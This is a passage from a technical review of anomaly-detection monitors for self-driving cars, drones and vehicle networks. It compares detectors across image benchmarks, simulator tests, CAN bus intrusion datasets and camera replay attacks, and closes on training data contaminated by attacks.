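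| SuperSimpleNet, artificial anomalous features | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

The backbone again changes the ranking. RD4AD beats STFPM by 0.07 with WideResNet but loses by 0.13 with MobileNet. A method's family does not predict its rank either. PatchCore and CFA both compare image patches with stored normal ones, yet PatchCore stays at 0.99 with every backbone while CFA ranges from 0.72 to 0.96. Dinomaly does very well although it is a reconstruction method. It reconstructs a pretrained network's features rather than pixels, which may be why it avoids the problems pixel autoencoders have with blur and rain.

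PatchCore is nearly perfect at picking out anomalous frames but among the worst at marking the object in them. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its memory bank, which doesn't account for a patch's position in the image. Drivers need to know where to look, so the anomaly map matters as much as the alarm. The map also helps check the AUROC, because a detector could flag the right frames for the wrong reason. Dinomaly's maps are much better, but they can go wrong on curves and tend to miss small objects and distant ones, which are the objects a fast car still has time to brake for.

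The methods differ far more in memory use and running time than in AUROC. On a computer with an Intel i5 processor, PaDiM with WideResNet used 3.9 GB of memory and took 24 seconds per image. Dinomaly with DeiT-Tiny used 38 MB and took 19 milliseconds, well within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 frames a second. Its pixel precision was the same as with DeiT-Small.

### From a ranking to an alarm

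Tests on fixed anomalies can rule out a weak candidate. SuperSimpleNet performed near chance with several backbones on AnoVox, so there is little reason to try those versions in a car. The ranking of the best methods is less certain, because the 1,850 frames come from ten scenes and contain far fewer independent situations.

An operator also needs to know how often the alarm will sound. At the threshold used by Keser and colleagues, which flags 5% of normal images, a camera at 20 frames a second would produce 3,600 false alarms an hour if driving resembled the test set. The real number could be higher or lower, because real driving includes scenes that no test set covers. Measuring it requires long recordings of normal driving.

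Genilotti and colleagues report F1, which depends on a threshold, but they chose the threshold that maximised F1 on the test images. A designer who has no anomalous images can't do this. F1 also depends on how common anomalies are. A detector that catches 95% of anomalous frames and flags 1% of normal ones has an F1 of about 0.95 when 14.8% of frames are anomalous, as in this test, but about 0.16 when one frame in 1,000 is.

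Detection delay also cannot be measured on still images, because they do not show when an anomaly begins. *Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos* (2024) addresses this with 120,000 video frames at 60 frames a second, and adds measures of stability over time and of accuracy when computing time is counted. The videos total about 33 minutes, which is too short to verify a rate of one false alarm an hour. Some anomalies can be recognised only from a sequence of frames, such as the sudden braking of the car ahead in the AnoVox scenes used by *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection* (2024). A single frame shows an ordinary car on an ordinary road, so the detectors in *AD4AD*, which all process one image at a time, could not be expected to flag the manoeuvre.

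Keser and colleagues tested whether flagged images would have caused errors, which is a separate question. They applied segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes to street scenes from India. On an OOD benchmark, every Indian image would count as an anomaly, and a detector that rejected them all would be perfect. Keser and colleagues instead ranked the images by how well they matched the Cityscapes features and kept only the best matches. They measured segmentation quality by mean overlap, the agreement between predicted and true regions averaged over classes.

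| Images kept | Mean overlap, ResNet-50 | Mean overlap, MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 34.2% |
| Best 75% | 44.7% | 35.4% |
| Best 50% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| Best 25% | 49.4% | 38.4% |

Quality rises at every step, so the anomaly score carries some, though limited, information about errors, even though the monitor has no access to the segmentation network. After rejecting three out of four images, the monitor still passed images on which the better of these two networks had a mean overlap below one half.

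## Tests in driving and flight simulators

In a closed-loop test, a system's own actions determine its next inputs. A car that overestimates a distance brakes late, and its camera then sees the obstacle from a position that a well-driven car would never reach. A simulator can reproduce this feedback without the danger of staging it on a road, whereas a fixed set of images cannot reproduce it. The simulator also records exactly when an anomaly such as rain began and whether the car crashed, so testers can measure the detection delay and find out whether the anomaly did any harm.

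### The emergency brake in rising rain

Cai and Koutsoukos ran their simulated emergency brake 200 times. Each run began with a rain setting between 0 and 10. After 10 to 30 frames the setting began to rise by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame, and it levelled off after 90 to 110 frames. In 108 runs the setting stayed below 20, the upper limit of the training data. In the other 92 it passed 20, and the researchers counted the images as anomalous from then on. The program stopped each run at the first alarm.

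In the table, N is the number of reconstructions per frame for the VAE detector and the number of frames in the sliding window for Deep SVDD. Each N has two alarm settings. No detector missed an anomalous run in any setting.

| Detector | N | Quicker setting | Slower setting | Median time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 2 false alarms, 17.9 frames' delay | 0, 19.8 frames | 18.7 ms |
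| VAE | 10 | 0, 18.7 | 0, 19.3 | 37.4 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 2, 17.6 | 0, 18.5 | 75.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | 2, 15.1 | 1, 20.9 | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 1, 14.4 | 0, 17.8 | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 1, 12.0 | 0, 13.3 | 2.2 ms |

With N = 20 and no false alarms, Deep SVDD raised the alarm about five frames sooner than the VAE, a quarter of a second in which a car at 97 km/h travels 7 m. But the detectors differ in their alarm rules as well as their scores, so the experiment cannot show that distance from a centre is the better score. A fairer test would apply the same sliding window to both.

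The difference in computing time is much larger. Cai and Koutsoukos write that all the times are much smaller than the 50 ms between frames, but they measured 75 ms for the VAE with 20 reconstructions. A simulator can pause until the monitor finishes, but in a moving car this version would have to skip at least every other frame, so its delay could be longer than the 18.5 frames in the table. With ten reconstructions, the VAE took less than 50 ms on the researchers' desktop computer, which had a fast graphics card.

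### Zero false alarms in 108 runs

At 95% confidence, zero false alarms in 108 independent runs rule out only false alarm rates above 2.7% per run. A detector with a false alarm rate of q per run has a probability of (1 − q)¹⁰⁸ of raising no false alarms, which falls to 5% at q ≈ 2.7%. With seven-second runs, that rate would mean about 14 false alarms an hour. By the same calculation, zero misses in 92 anomalous runs are compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.2%.

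Even these limits assume that the researchers fixed the alarm settings before the runs, but Cai and Koutsoukos do not describe using separate runs to choose their thresholds. The false alarm count in the table is sensitive to tuning. For Deep SVDD with N = 20, raising the threshold from 16 to 17 removed the only false alarm, and a new set of normal runs might well include one that exceeds 17.

The normal runs also resemble the training data more closely than real driving would, with the same stopped car ahead and the same range of rain. The test did not include a new road or an unfamiliar truck, either of which could trigger an alarm even if the distance estimate is good.

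### What the delay costs

In the crash described earlier, the rain setting passed 20 after two seconds. An alarm 18 frames later would have come at 2.9 seconds. If the car had been slowing steadily from 97 km/h until then, as in a normal seven-second stop, it would have been about 36 m from the obstacle and still moving at 57 km/h. Hard braking at 7 m/s² from that speed takes about 18 m, so a backup controller would have had roughly one second to take over. That is enough time for an automatic switch, but probably not for a driver who had not been watching the road.

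Cai and Koutsoukos did not simulate a takeover, since each run ended at the alarm. They also measured the delay from when the rain left the training range, which is not necessarily when it became dangerous. In 18 frames the rain setting rises by only 2 to 9 points, so the alarm may come before the distance estimate has become much worse, but a lens that suddenly iced over would not allow that extra time.

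### Lines painted on the road

In their second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos applied the monitors to a network that comes with CARLA and turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. An attacker paints two black lines on the road to make the car follow a chosen path. Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 105 of these attacks on a right turn, varying the positions and angles of the lines. The car crashed in 69 of the attacks, and the monitors detected all 105.

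However, the researchers report no test runs without an attack, and a monitor whose alarm never stopped would also have detected all 105. False alarms are a real concern because the monitors learned from only 506 images, taken at noon in clear or cloudy weather, while the driving network learned from 14 hours of human driving. The monitors might therefore raise an alarm at dusk on a road that the network handles well.

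In 36 runs, about a third of the total, the lines caused no crash. An alarm in those runs was correct as a sign of an anomaly but wrong as a prediction of a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether a monitor could use the images alone to distinguish lines that cause a crash from lines that don't. They also leave to later research the case of an attacker who designs lines to fool both the driving network and the monitor.

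### Predicting crashes from reconstruction error

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) aimed to predict crashes. Their system, SelfOracle, monitors neural networks that steer a car in Udacity's driving simulator. They recorded 72 two-lap runs, covering three driving networks, three tracks and eight conditions. The conditions were the sunny weather of the training data, a day–night cycle, rain, snow, fog and combinations of these last four. Whenever the car hit something or left the road, the simulator put it back on the track.

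SelfOracle averages the reconstruction error over recent frames and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on nominal images. They then choose the value that errors drawn from this distribution would exceed with a given probability, such as 5%. Unlike a conformal p-value, this threshold gives the intended false alarm rate only if the errors follow the fitted distribution.

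The researchers ran the monitors on the recordings afterwards. They divided each recording into windows of about three seconds and counted a prediction only if it came more than four seconds before the failure. The table shows results for a 5% threshold.

| Basis of the score | AUROC | Failures predicted | Normal windows flagged, changed conditions | Normal windows flagged, sunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
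| VAE | 0.924 | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder with one hidden layer | 0.907 | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Network that predicts the next frame | 0.915 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Distance to stored training images | 0.799 | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The network that predicts the next frame had almost the same AUROC as the VAE but predicted only 10% of the failures, because its fitted threshold was much too high. The fit worked well for the VAE in sunny weather, where 4.6% of windows exceeded a threshold set for 5%.

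In their introduction, Stocco and Calzana report the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but their results table gives 4.6%. At that higher rate, an hour of sunny driving would produce about 55 false alarms if every flagged window caused a separate alarm. With a 1% threshold, the VAE flagged 0.2% of sunny windows but predicted 56% of failures. With the 5% threshold, only 28% of its alarms in the changed conditions preceded a failure in the required window.

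Surprisingly, predictions up to six seconds ahead were almost as good as later ones. Stocco and Calzana suggest treating this result with caution because the rain, fog and darkness in their runs build up gradually over a minute, so the images look unusual long before the car leaves the road. The monitor may be detecting conditions in which crashes are common rather than the approach of a particular crash.

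### Flawed networks in good weather

A driving network can also fail in familiar conditions because its training went wrong. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, included such failures in a comparison of SelfOracle with three other kinds of monitor. None of them needs labelled failures:

- ThirdEye uses attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the driving network's output.
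- Monte Carlo dropout runs one driving network many times, with random units switched off, and measures how much the steering angle varies.
- A deep ensemble consists of several driving networks trained from different random starting weights. Its score is the variance of their steering angles.

The 265 failures came from the Udacity simulator. Some occurred in severe weather or darkness and others in milder weather. A third group occurred in sunshine, with driving networks that researchers had deliberately made faulty. Each cell gives the share of failures predicted and, in brackets, the share of alarms that were correct, both averaged over predictions one to three seconds ahead.

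| Monitor | Severe conditions | Milder weather | Flawed networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% (72%) | 84% (44%) | 57% (65%) |
| ThirdEye | 94% (19%) | 75% (12%) | 95% (43%) |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 96% (22%) | 83% (26%) | 95% (63%) |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% (42%) | 89% (91%) | 92% (100%) |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% (100%) | 90% (91%) | 93% (98%) |

SelfOracle did well in severe conditions but missed many failures of flawed networks when the road and weather looked familiar. It predicted 82% of these failures one second ahead but 41% three seconds ahead, probably because the view became unusual only after the car began to drift.

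The ensembles' scores were also computed without inspecting the flawed networks. Grewal and colleagues trained the ensembles themselves and ran them on existing recordings. The ensembles probably succeeded because their score measures disagreement about steering. A patch of unusual scenery can raise the reconstruction error without affecting how the car should steer, while a small shift out of the lane changes few pixels but greatly affects how the car should steer. Unlike an autoencoder, however, an ensemble requires the steering angles that go with the training images.

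The comparison somewhat overstates the performance of all the monitors, because Grewal and colleagues chose the best threshold level for each from the same results. They also set the thresholds on only three sunny runs, one for each group of failures, so the figures for correct alarms are based on little normal driving. The speed advantage of a small ensemble is clearer. Five networks took 2.5 ms per image, compared with 12.8 ms for SelfOracle and 13.6 ms for Monte Carlo dropout with 32 passes. ThirdEye was far slower than any of them because it had to compute attention maps.

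### Handing over the steering

In Ramakrishna and colleagues' CARLA tests, a network steered the car until the β-VAE detector flagged an image, and the simulator's autopilot then took over. Each test lasted 20 seconds. In three scenes, rain, brightness or both went outside the training range after two seconds, and a fourth scene used an unfamiliar road. The researchers compared the detector with Deep SVDD and a reconstruction VAE on a single processor core, to imitate a small onboard computer.

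| Detector | Average delay | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, five chosen variables | 12.6 frames | 74 ms | 2.5 GB |
| Deep SVDD | 11 frames | 41 ms | 3.2 GB |
| Reconstruction VAE | 13 frames | 53 ms | 3.6 GB |

Deep SVDD was again the fastest, but by a far smaller margin than in the braking experiment, where the slowest VAE took 34 times as long. Running times depend on the program and the computer as much as on the type of detector, so a designer has to measure them on the hardware the vehicle will carry.

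The β-VAE's main advantage is that it can suggest a cause for an alarm. When the rain increased, the variable chosen for rain responded but the one for brightness did not. On the unfamiliar road, the detector raised an alarm while both variables stayed below their thresholds, which correctly indicated another cause. Ramakrishna and colleagues report a "precision" of 46% on this road, compared with about 1% for the other detectors, but their formula calculates what is usually called recall, the share of relevant cases found. The comparison also favours the β-VAE, because the other detectors had no output for an unknown cause.

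The handover took place under easy conditions. The car moved at 0.5 m/s, so it travelled only half a metre during a one-second delay, compared with 27 m in the braking example. The autopilot took its information directly from the simulator, so rain did not affect it, whereas a real backup controller has to rely on sensors exposed to the same rain. The researchers measured detection, delay, computing time and memory, but not how many crashes the handover prevented.

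### Other streets and other kinds of rain

Most of these tests used training and test images from the same simulator. In *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) tested detectors on images from a different source than the training images. They built their own versions of two earlier types of detector, a reconstruction VAE and a β-VAE. They trained each on simulated street scenes from the Synthia dataset or real ones from nuScenes, then tested it on the other dataset. In six of eight tests, the AUROC was around or below 0.5, so the detectors could no longer tell normal scenes from anomalies. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the networks encoding the background, such as buildings, along with everything else.

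Their alternative uses optical flow, which estimates how far each part of an image moves from one frame to the next and removes most of the scenery. One encoder compresses the horizontal motion over seven frames and another the vertical motion, and the anomaly score is the sum of their KL terms. This detector's AUROC fell by at most 0.026 when it was trained on real scenes and tested on simulated ones, and by 0.053 to 0.064 in the opposite direction.

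The test also included 60 simulated episodes of unusual motion, such as a car cutting in or a crash ahead. At a threshold that caught 95% of these anomalies, 48% of the detector's alarms were correct, compared with about 40% for the earlier types. The detector's figure rose to 83% when the researchers replaced the standard normal prior with a narrower one fitted to the training data and changed the training objective to suit it. Turns at a junction counted as anomalies because the simulated training scenes showed only straight driving, so an alarm during a harmless turn was scored as correct.

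Feng and colleagues also ran a detector on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with an added chip for neural networks. It took 58.3 ms per result, fast enough for 17 frames a second, but to reach that speed they had to use the motion between only two frames instead of seven. In tests of the uncompressed models on simulated scenes, that change lowered the share of correct alarms for unusual motion from 79% to 37%, so the version that runs on the Raspberry Pi is much less accurate than the one that gave the best results. Their reconstruction VAE took 492 ms on the same hardware because most of the decoder could not run on the added chip.

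Artificial rain is another weak point, because a detector's success with one rain effect is weak evidence that it will detect another. Feng and colleagues added rain to both datasets with the same graphics software. Their reconstruction VAE reached an AUROC of 0.871 for rain on the real streets but less than 0.5 on the simulated ones. They suspect that white streaks stand out better against the darker real images. Keser and colleagues had similarly found that a detector caught all artificial rain but missed a third of real rain.

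Besides changing the image, real rain lengthens stopping distances, which would use up much of the one second that the backup controller had in the braking example. It can also disturb lidar and make other drivers slow down. The braking simulation includes none of these other effects, and the Udacity tests covered lane keeping without city traffic.

Ramakrishna and colleagues had further difficulties when they applied their β-VAE to real photographs from the nuImages dataset. They trained it on streets with both traffic and pedestrians and tested it on 70 images in which one of the two was missing, though a street without pedestrians poses little danger. It flagged 65 of the images, but the evidence grew slowly, which they attribute to sun glare, trees and traffic lights in the background. They also found few real scenes in which just one feature, such as brightness, changed gradually, whereas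 they could generate such scenes in CARLA.

### Drones that hesitate

A monitor can also track a system's behaviour instead of its sensor inputs. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to drones controlled by PX4, an open-source autopilot. When obstacles block the route, PX4's avoidance software sends the autopilot a new path and heading. The simulated drone has a single forward-facing camera and must turn to view its surroundings, so repeated changes of heading are a sign of uncertainty.

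The researchers selected a training set and two test sets from more than 5,000 simulated flights. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct five-second sequences of heading commands. The training data included only sequences after which the drone stayed more than 3 m from every obstacle for 50 seconds. Nobody had to label these sequences, but selecting them relied on exact distances from the simulator. The monitor raises an alarm when the average reconstruction error over four successive, overlapping sequences exceeds a fixed threshold.

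Three of the researchers then looked at plots of the test flights and judged whether each was safe and whether the drone hesitated.

| | First test set (189 flights) | Second test set (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant flights that were unsafe | 50% | 74% |
| Unsafe flights with hesitation | 64% | 89% |
| Hesitant flights detected (correct alarms) | 84% (90%) | 93% (96%) |
| Unsafe flights detected (correct alarms) | 52% (43%) | 87% (74%) |

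The monitor was good at detecting hesitation but worse at predicting danger. A better autoencoder could not fully solve this, because some drones flew too close to an obstacle without hesitating, and others hesitated and then found a safe way through. In both test sets, the monitor raised an alarm in about 10% of the safe flights.

Hesitation was a much better sign of danger in the second test set than in the first, which shows how much a result can depend on the program that creates the scenarios. For the second set, the program placed two obstacles closer and closer together to force the drone into the gap. For the first, it also varied the obstacles' sizes and angles and favoured layouts in which repeated flights took different paths. Real flights may not resemble the second set.

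On average, the first alarm came 50 seconds before the drone was within 1 m of an obstacle in the first set and 42 seconds before in the second. The drone was about 3.5 m from the obstacle when the alarm came. These long warnings were possible because a drone, unlike a car on a motorway, can hover while it looks for a path. The obstacles were also stationary boxes, and a moving obstacle such as a bird or another drone could leave far less time.

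### Training on simulated collisions

Simulators can produce crashes easily, so a designer may prefer to train a monitor on them directly. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) did this in *EvoEye* for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, using the CARLA simulator. Their monitor receives the objects Apollo has detected and their predicted paths, along with the car's planned path and control commands. It learns from simulated runs labelled at each moment by whether a collision follows within three seconds, so it is not unsupervised in this report's sense.

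A search program then looks for scenarios in which the monitor misses a collision or raises a false alarm. It varies conditions such as the positions and speeds of other vehicles, and tries less explored combinations to avoid repeatedly finding the same weakness. The new runs become training data, and the cycle repeats until the time for simulation runs out.

With a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe frames, the monitor detected 15.2 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than the best competing method in one scenario and 23.8 points more in another. The monitor ran in 6.26 ms on an ordinary processor. Retraining on the scenarios found by the search raised the F1 score on previously missed dangerous cases by up to 9.7 points over the best alternative. A 5% false-alarm rate would still be far too high for an alarm triggered by single frames. Cheng and colleagues also point out that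 three seconds may not be enough to intervene.

Training on collisions addresses a weakness shared by the other experiments. An unsupervised monitor responds to unfamiliar input whether or not it is dangerous, while EvoEye can learn to ignore harmless novelty and to recognise a dangerous situation made up of familiar parts. However, EvoEye depends on the simulator to produce the right kinds of failure. A monitor trained on collisions between vehicles may not recognise the danger when a smeared lens hides a pedestrian from Apollo's object detector.

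A designer can also use simulated failures only for testing. The same search could look for runs in which an unsupervised monitor raises no alarm before a crash. The monitor would still be trained only on normal operation, and the designer would find some of the crashes it misses before it is used on the road.

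## Detecting attacks that were never labelled

Unlike rain, an attacker can choose changes that a monitor does not check for. Each message or camera frame in an attack may look normal on its own, with only the timing, the order or the agreement with other signals wrong. For example, a camera feed that repeats two seconds of an earlier approach contains only genuine images, so a monitor that scores each image separately cannot detect the replay.

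### Messages inside a vehicle

The small computers that run a car's engine, brakes and other functions mostly communicate over the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. Each message consists mainly of an identifier, which also sets its priority, and up to eight bytes of data. Every computer on the bus receives every message, but the protocol provides no way to check who sent it. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, distinguish three kinds of attack:

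- **Fabrication.** The attacker adds messages, such as a flood of high-priority ones that blocks the bus, or false engine speeds among the real ones.
- **Suspension.** The attacker silences one of the computers.
- **Masquerade.** The attacker silences a computer and sends false messages in its place, with the same identifier and at the same rate.

Suppose a computer reports the wheel speeds every 10 ms. If an attacker adds false reports at the same rate, the average interval falls to 5 ms, and a monitor can detect this without reading the data. In a masquerade, the interval stays at 10 ms, so the monitor has to check whether the reported speeds fit their recent history and the other signals on the bus.

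*A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (Althunayyan, Javed and Rana, 2025) reviews 27 papers on detecting unknown attacks. Four detectors use only the message identifiers and their timing, six use only the data, and 17 use both. Many are recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier messages. They predict the next message or reconstruct a stretch of traffic, and use the error as the anomaly score. Several papers train a separate network for each identifier. This approach takes more memory and can miss messages that are normal individually but not in combination.

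Normal behaviour differs between identifiers, since a 100 ms gap between messages may be routine for a door sensor but abnormal for a brake. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) therefore measures each identifier against its own baseline, on the assumption that attackers reuse legitimate identifiers.

Althunayyan and colleagues write that all 27 detectors train on normal data, but their table marks one as supervised. Another passes its prediction errors to a classifier that sorts them into normal and attack, which usually requires labelled examples of both. According to the survey, a modern car's traffic is around 2,000 messages a second. At that rate, wrongly flagging 1% of normal messages would mean 72,000 false alarms an hour.

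### The same detector on another car

About a third of the 27 papers used a version of the Car-Hacking dataset, recorded on a Hyundai Sonata. Koltai and colleagues point out that its attacks took place while the car was stationary, but its normal traffic was recorded while the car was being driven. A detector could score well by recognising a parked car. In another common dataset, OTIDS, the supposed impersonation attack leaves the real messages on the bus, so it is a fabrication attack. Five papers used the Survival Analysis dataset, whose attacks *ATHENA* (2025) describes as simple and easy to detect. Only three of the 27 list masquerade attacks by name.

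Koltai and colleagues trained five detectors on attack-free traffic from seven public datasets to find out how much the dataset matters. The table shows the balanced accuracy of three of the detectors on five of the datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks detected and the share of normal cases accepted, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Dataset | Association rules between messages | Sequences of identifiers | One-class support vector machine |
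|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS (Kia) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 89.0% |
| Car-Hacking (Hyundai) | 98.8% | 82.8% | 98.3% |
| DAGA (Volvo) | 67.6% | 99.8% | 56.6% |
| ROAD | 57.8% | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| CrySyS | 97.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |

Each detector did well on the data its designers used. The one based on identifier sequences was almost perfect on DAGA, which comes from the same paper as the method, but close to chance on ROAD. The other two are autoencoders that need decoded signals, such as speed in km/h. Both reached about 91% on SynCAN, an artificial dataset, but between 59% and 76% on real traffic from ROAD and CrySyS.

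The choice of measure can hide such failures. On OTIDS, the association rules had an F1 score of 79.6% despite a balanced accuracy of 50%. A detector that flags everything would get the same F1 if 66% of the cases were attacks. Koltai and colleagues also left out a widely cited method after finding that its paper had swapped the counts of detected attacks and accepted normal cases, a mistake its authors confirmed.

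Evidence on masquerades is especially limited. ROAD contains attacks recorded on a real car on a test stand, and its imitation masquerades were made by deleting the legitimate messages from those recordings. *Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026) still relied on these recordings in November 2026. Its 468 experiments apply 36 settings to the same 13 recordings, only one of which contains a false engine temperature.

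### Traffic between vehicles

Connected vehicles also exchange data with one another, with roadside equipment and with cloud services. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (Boone, Seyfi and Afghah, 2025) presents a monitor for this traffic. A recurrent autoencoder reads sequences of 25 network flows, records that summarise communication over a period, and scores each sequence by its reconstruction error.

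Boone and colleagues were concerned that the codes of normal and malicious traffic would overlap, so that the network would rebuild attacks too well. They therefore added a triplet loss on the codes:

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m).

Here *a* is the code of a normal sequence, *p* is the code of the same sequence with a little noise added, and *n* is the code of a different normal sequence. The distance between two codes is *d*, and *m* is a chosen margin. With *m* = 1 and distances from *a* of 0.2 to *p* and 0.5 to *n*, the loss is 0.7. The loss is zero when *n* is at least 1 farther from *a* than *p* is.

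None of the three sequences comes from an attack, so the method is unsupervised. Some contrastive detectors do use attack examples. In *CP-Guard+*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) use a contrastive loss to separate honest from malicious participants among vehicles that share what their sensors perceive, but they train on examples of both and had to create a dataset of malicious ones.

Boone and colleagues found no vehicle dataset that adequately covered attacks through the network, so they used traffic from home devices and industrial equipment. All the models in the table trained only on normal traffic.

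| Method | Home: normal accepted | Home: attacks detected | Industrial: normal accepted | Industrial: attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 99.9% | 66.6% | 95.0% | 99.99% |
| Autoencoder with triplet loss | 99.1% | 97.3% | 99.1% | 100% |
| VAE with triplet loss | 96.2% | 96.9% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Deep SVDD | 88.3% | 77.8% | 99.96% | 90.1% |

The triplet loss helped most on home traffic, where the plain autoencoder missed a third of the attacks. The improved network detected all password-guessing attacks, 99% of reconnaissance attacks and 92% of denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system with requests.

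These results are for the best of many weightings of the two losses. Averaged over all weightings, the network accepted 94.1% of normal home traffic and detected 95.7% of attacks. Without labelled attacks, an operator would not know which weighting to choose. The threshold is also unreliable because it is a percentile of the errors on the training data. At the 95th percentile, the monitor flagged 13% of new normal sequences instead of the expected 5%, and at the 90th it flagged 22% instead of 10%. A separate calibration set would avoid this problem. The larger uncertainty is whether the results carry over to moving vehicles, whose communication partners change constantly.

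### Replayed and frozen camera images

Cai and Koutsoukos (2023), in *Real-time detection of deception attacks in cyber-physical systems*, extended their monitor for the simulated emergency brake from single images to sequences. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a code, a recurrent network predicts the codes of the next N frames, and the decoder turns these into predicted images. Each new image x(t) then gets N scores,

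s(t, k) = ‖x(t) − x̂(t | t − k)‖², for k = 1, …, N,

where x̂(t | t − k) is the prediction made k frames earlier. Predictions from further back are less accurate, so each k has its own calibration scores. The monitor combines the resulting N p-values in a mixture martingale and adds up the evidence with CUSUM.

The older predictions help detect attacks that change the images gradually. If the feed starts running backwards, each frame differs little from the one before. But after ten frames, the feed shows the obstacle farther away than when the attack began, while a prediction made just before the attack shows it nearer.

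The researchers recorded the training data on one stretch of simulated road with one obstacle. They tested each attack in 100 runs and used another 100 normal runs to count false alarms. The new monitor uses N = 20 and the same settings throughout the table. The older monitor scores single frames, and its settings vary.

| Attack | Single frames: missed | Single frames: false alarms | Sequences: missed | Sequences: false alarms | Sequences: average delay |
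|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 40 earlier frames | 71 | 26 | 0 | 14 | 0.8 frames |
| Feed running backwards | 75 | 17 | 0 | 14 | 17.7 frames |
| Frozen image | 100 | 0 | 16 | 14 | 16.0 frames |

Modelling the sequence clearly helps, but the false alarm rate is far too high for a car. A run lasts about ten seconds, so 14 false alarms in 100 runs would mean about 50 an hour. In these three tests, every listed setting of the new monitor gave false alarms in 12 to 16 of the 100 normal runs, although Cai and Koutsoukos state that error rates were below 10% in most experiments. They conclude that the monitor isn't accurate enough to guarantee safety.

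(Anyone rebuilding the monitor should note a problem in the printed CUSUM rule, which adds M − δ per frame. With the table's settings, δ = −2 and a threshold of 57, it would raise an alarm in every run within 30 frames. The experiments probably used the logarithm of M, as the earlier detector did.)

The method can also check whether the images are consistent with the vehicle's own commands. In a simulated car race, the recurrent network received the control signals as well as the image codes, and an attacker replaced the commands on their way to the car. With N = 20, one setting missed 18 of 100 attacks and raised false alarms in 7 of 100 normal runs. The experiment assumes that the attacker does not also tamper with the sensor data.

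Results were better on five sensor and control signals from a real water treatment testbed. The monitor detected all ten attacks with nine false alarms in four days. The signals were few and the process repetitive, so this rate is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on camera images from a road.

### Attacks in the training data

The recordings used to train a monitor may already contain an attack or fault that nobody noticed. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much this harms detection, using data from the same water treatment testbed. They added attack samples equal to 1% to 10% of the size of the normal training data, and left the data for setting thresholds and testing unchanged.

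| Detector | F1, clean training data | Lowest F1 with contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.439 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.565 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest example | 0.848 | 0.200 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.746 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.768 |

With only 1% contamination, the nearest-example detector fell to 0.335 and the recurrent autoencoder to 0.440. The two detectors that were weakest on clean data held up best. A few bad samples can distort the scores of a nearest-example detector, as the fallen ladder did in the bank of stored images, but they barely change the directions that principal component analysis extracts. The test is severe for most of the detectors because a random split put neighbouring moments of the same attack into both training and test data. It therefore measures how well they detect an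 attack that recurs, and detection of an entirely different attack might suffer less.

Contaminated calibration data would cause a further problem, even if the network were perfect. Suppose 20 of the 2,040 calibration scores for the simulated brake came from an unnoticed attack. A new attack that scores above every normal image but below those 20 would have a p-value of 21/2,041, or about 1%, so a monitor that raises an alarm only when the p-value is below 0.5% would miss it.

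One remedy is to let the detector reduce the influence of suspicious training examples. In Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, the researchers first train the detector normally. They then give each example a weight based on its anomaly score s,

w = 1 / (1 + exp(α(s − β))),

retrain with these weights and repeat. β is the median score, and α is 4 divided by the distance from the median to the lowest or highest score, whichever is closer. If the lowest score is 1, the median 3 and the highest 11, then α = 2. An example with a score of 1 gets a weight of 0.98, one at the median gets 0.5, and one with a score of 5 gets only 0.02.

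The table shows the average AUROC on handwritten digits, with one digit as normal and others mixed into its training data.

| Share of anomalies | Deep SVDD | Deep SVDD, reweighted | Autoencoder | Autoencoder, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.910 | 0.912 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| 5% | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| 10% | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| 20% | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.796 |

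Reweighting recovers almost none of the loss here, but it worked much better on some tabular datasets. On satellite data with 31.6% anomalies, it raised Deep SVDD's score from 0.682 to 0.807 and the autoencoder's from 0.620 to 0.702. On heart data, however, it lowered the autoencoder's score from 0.707 to 0.687.

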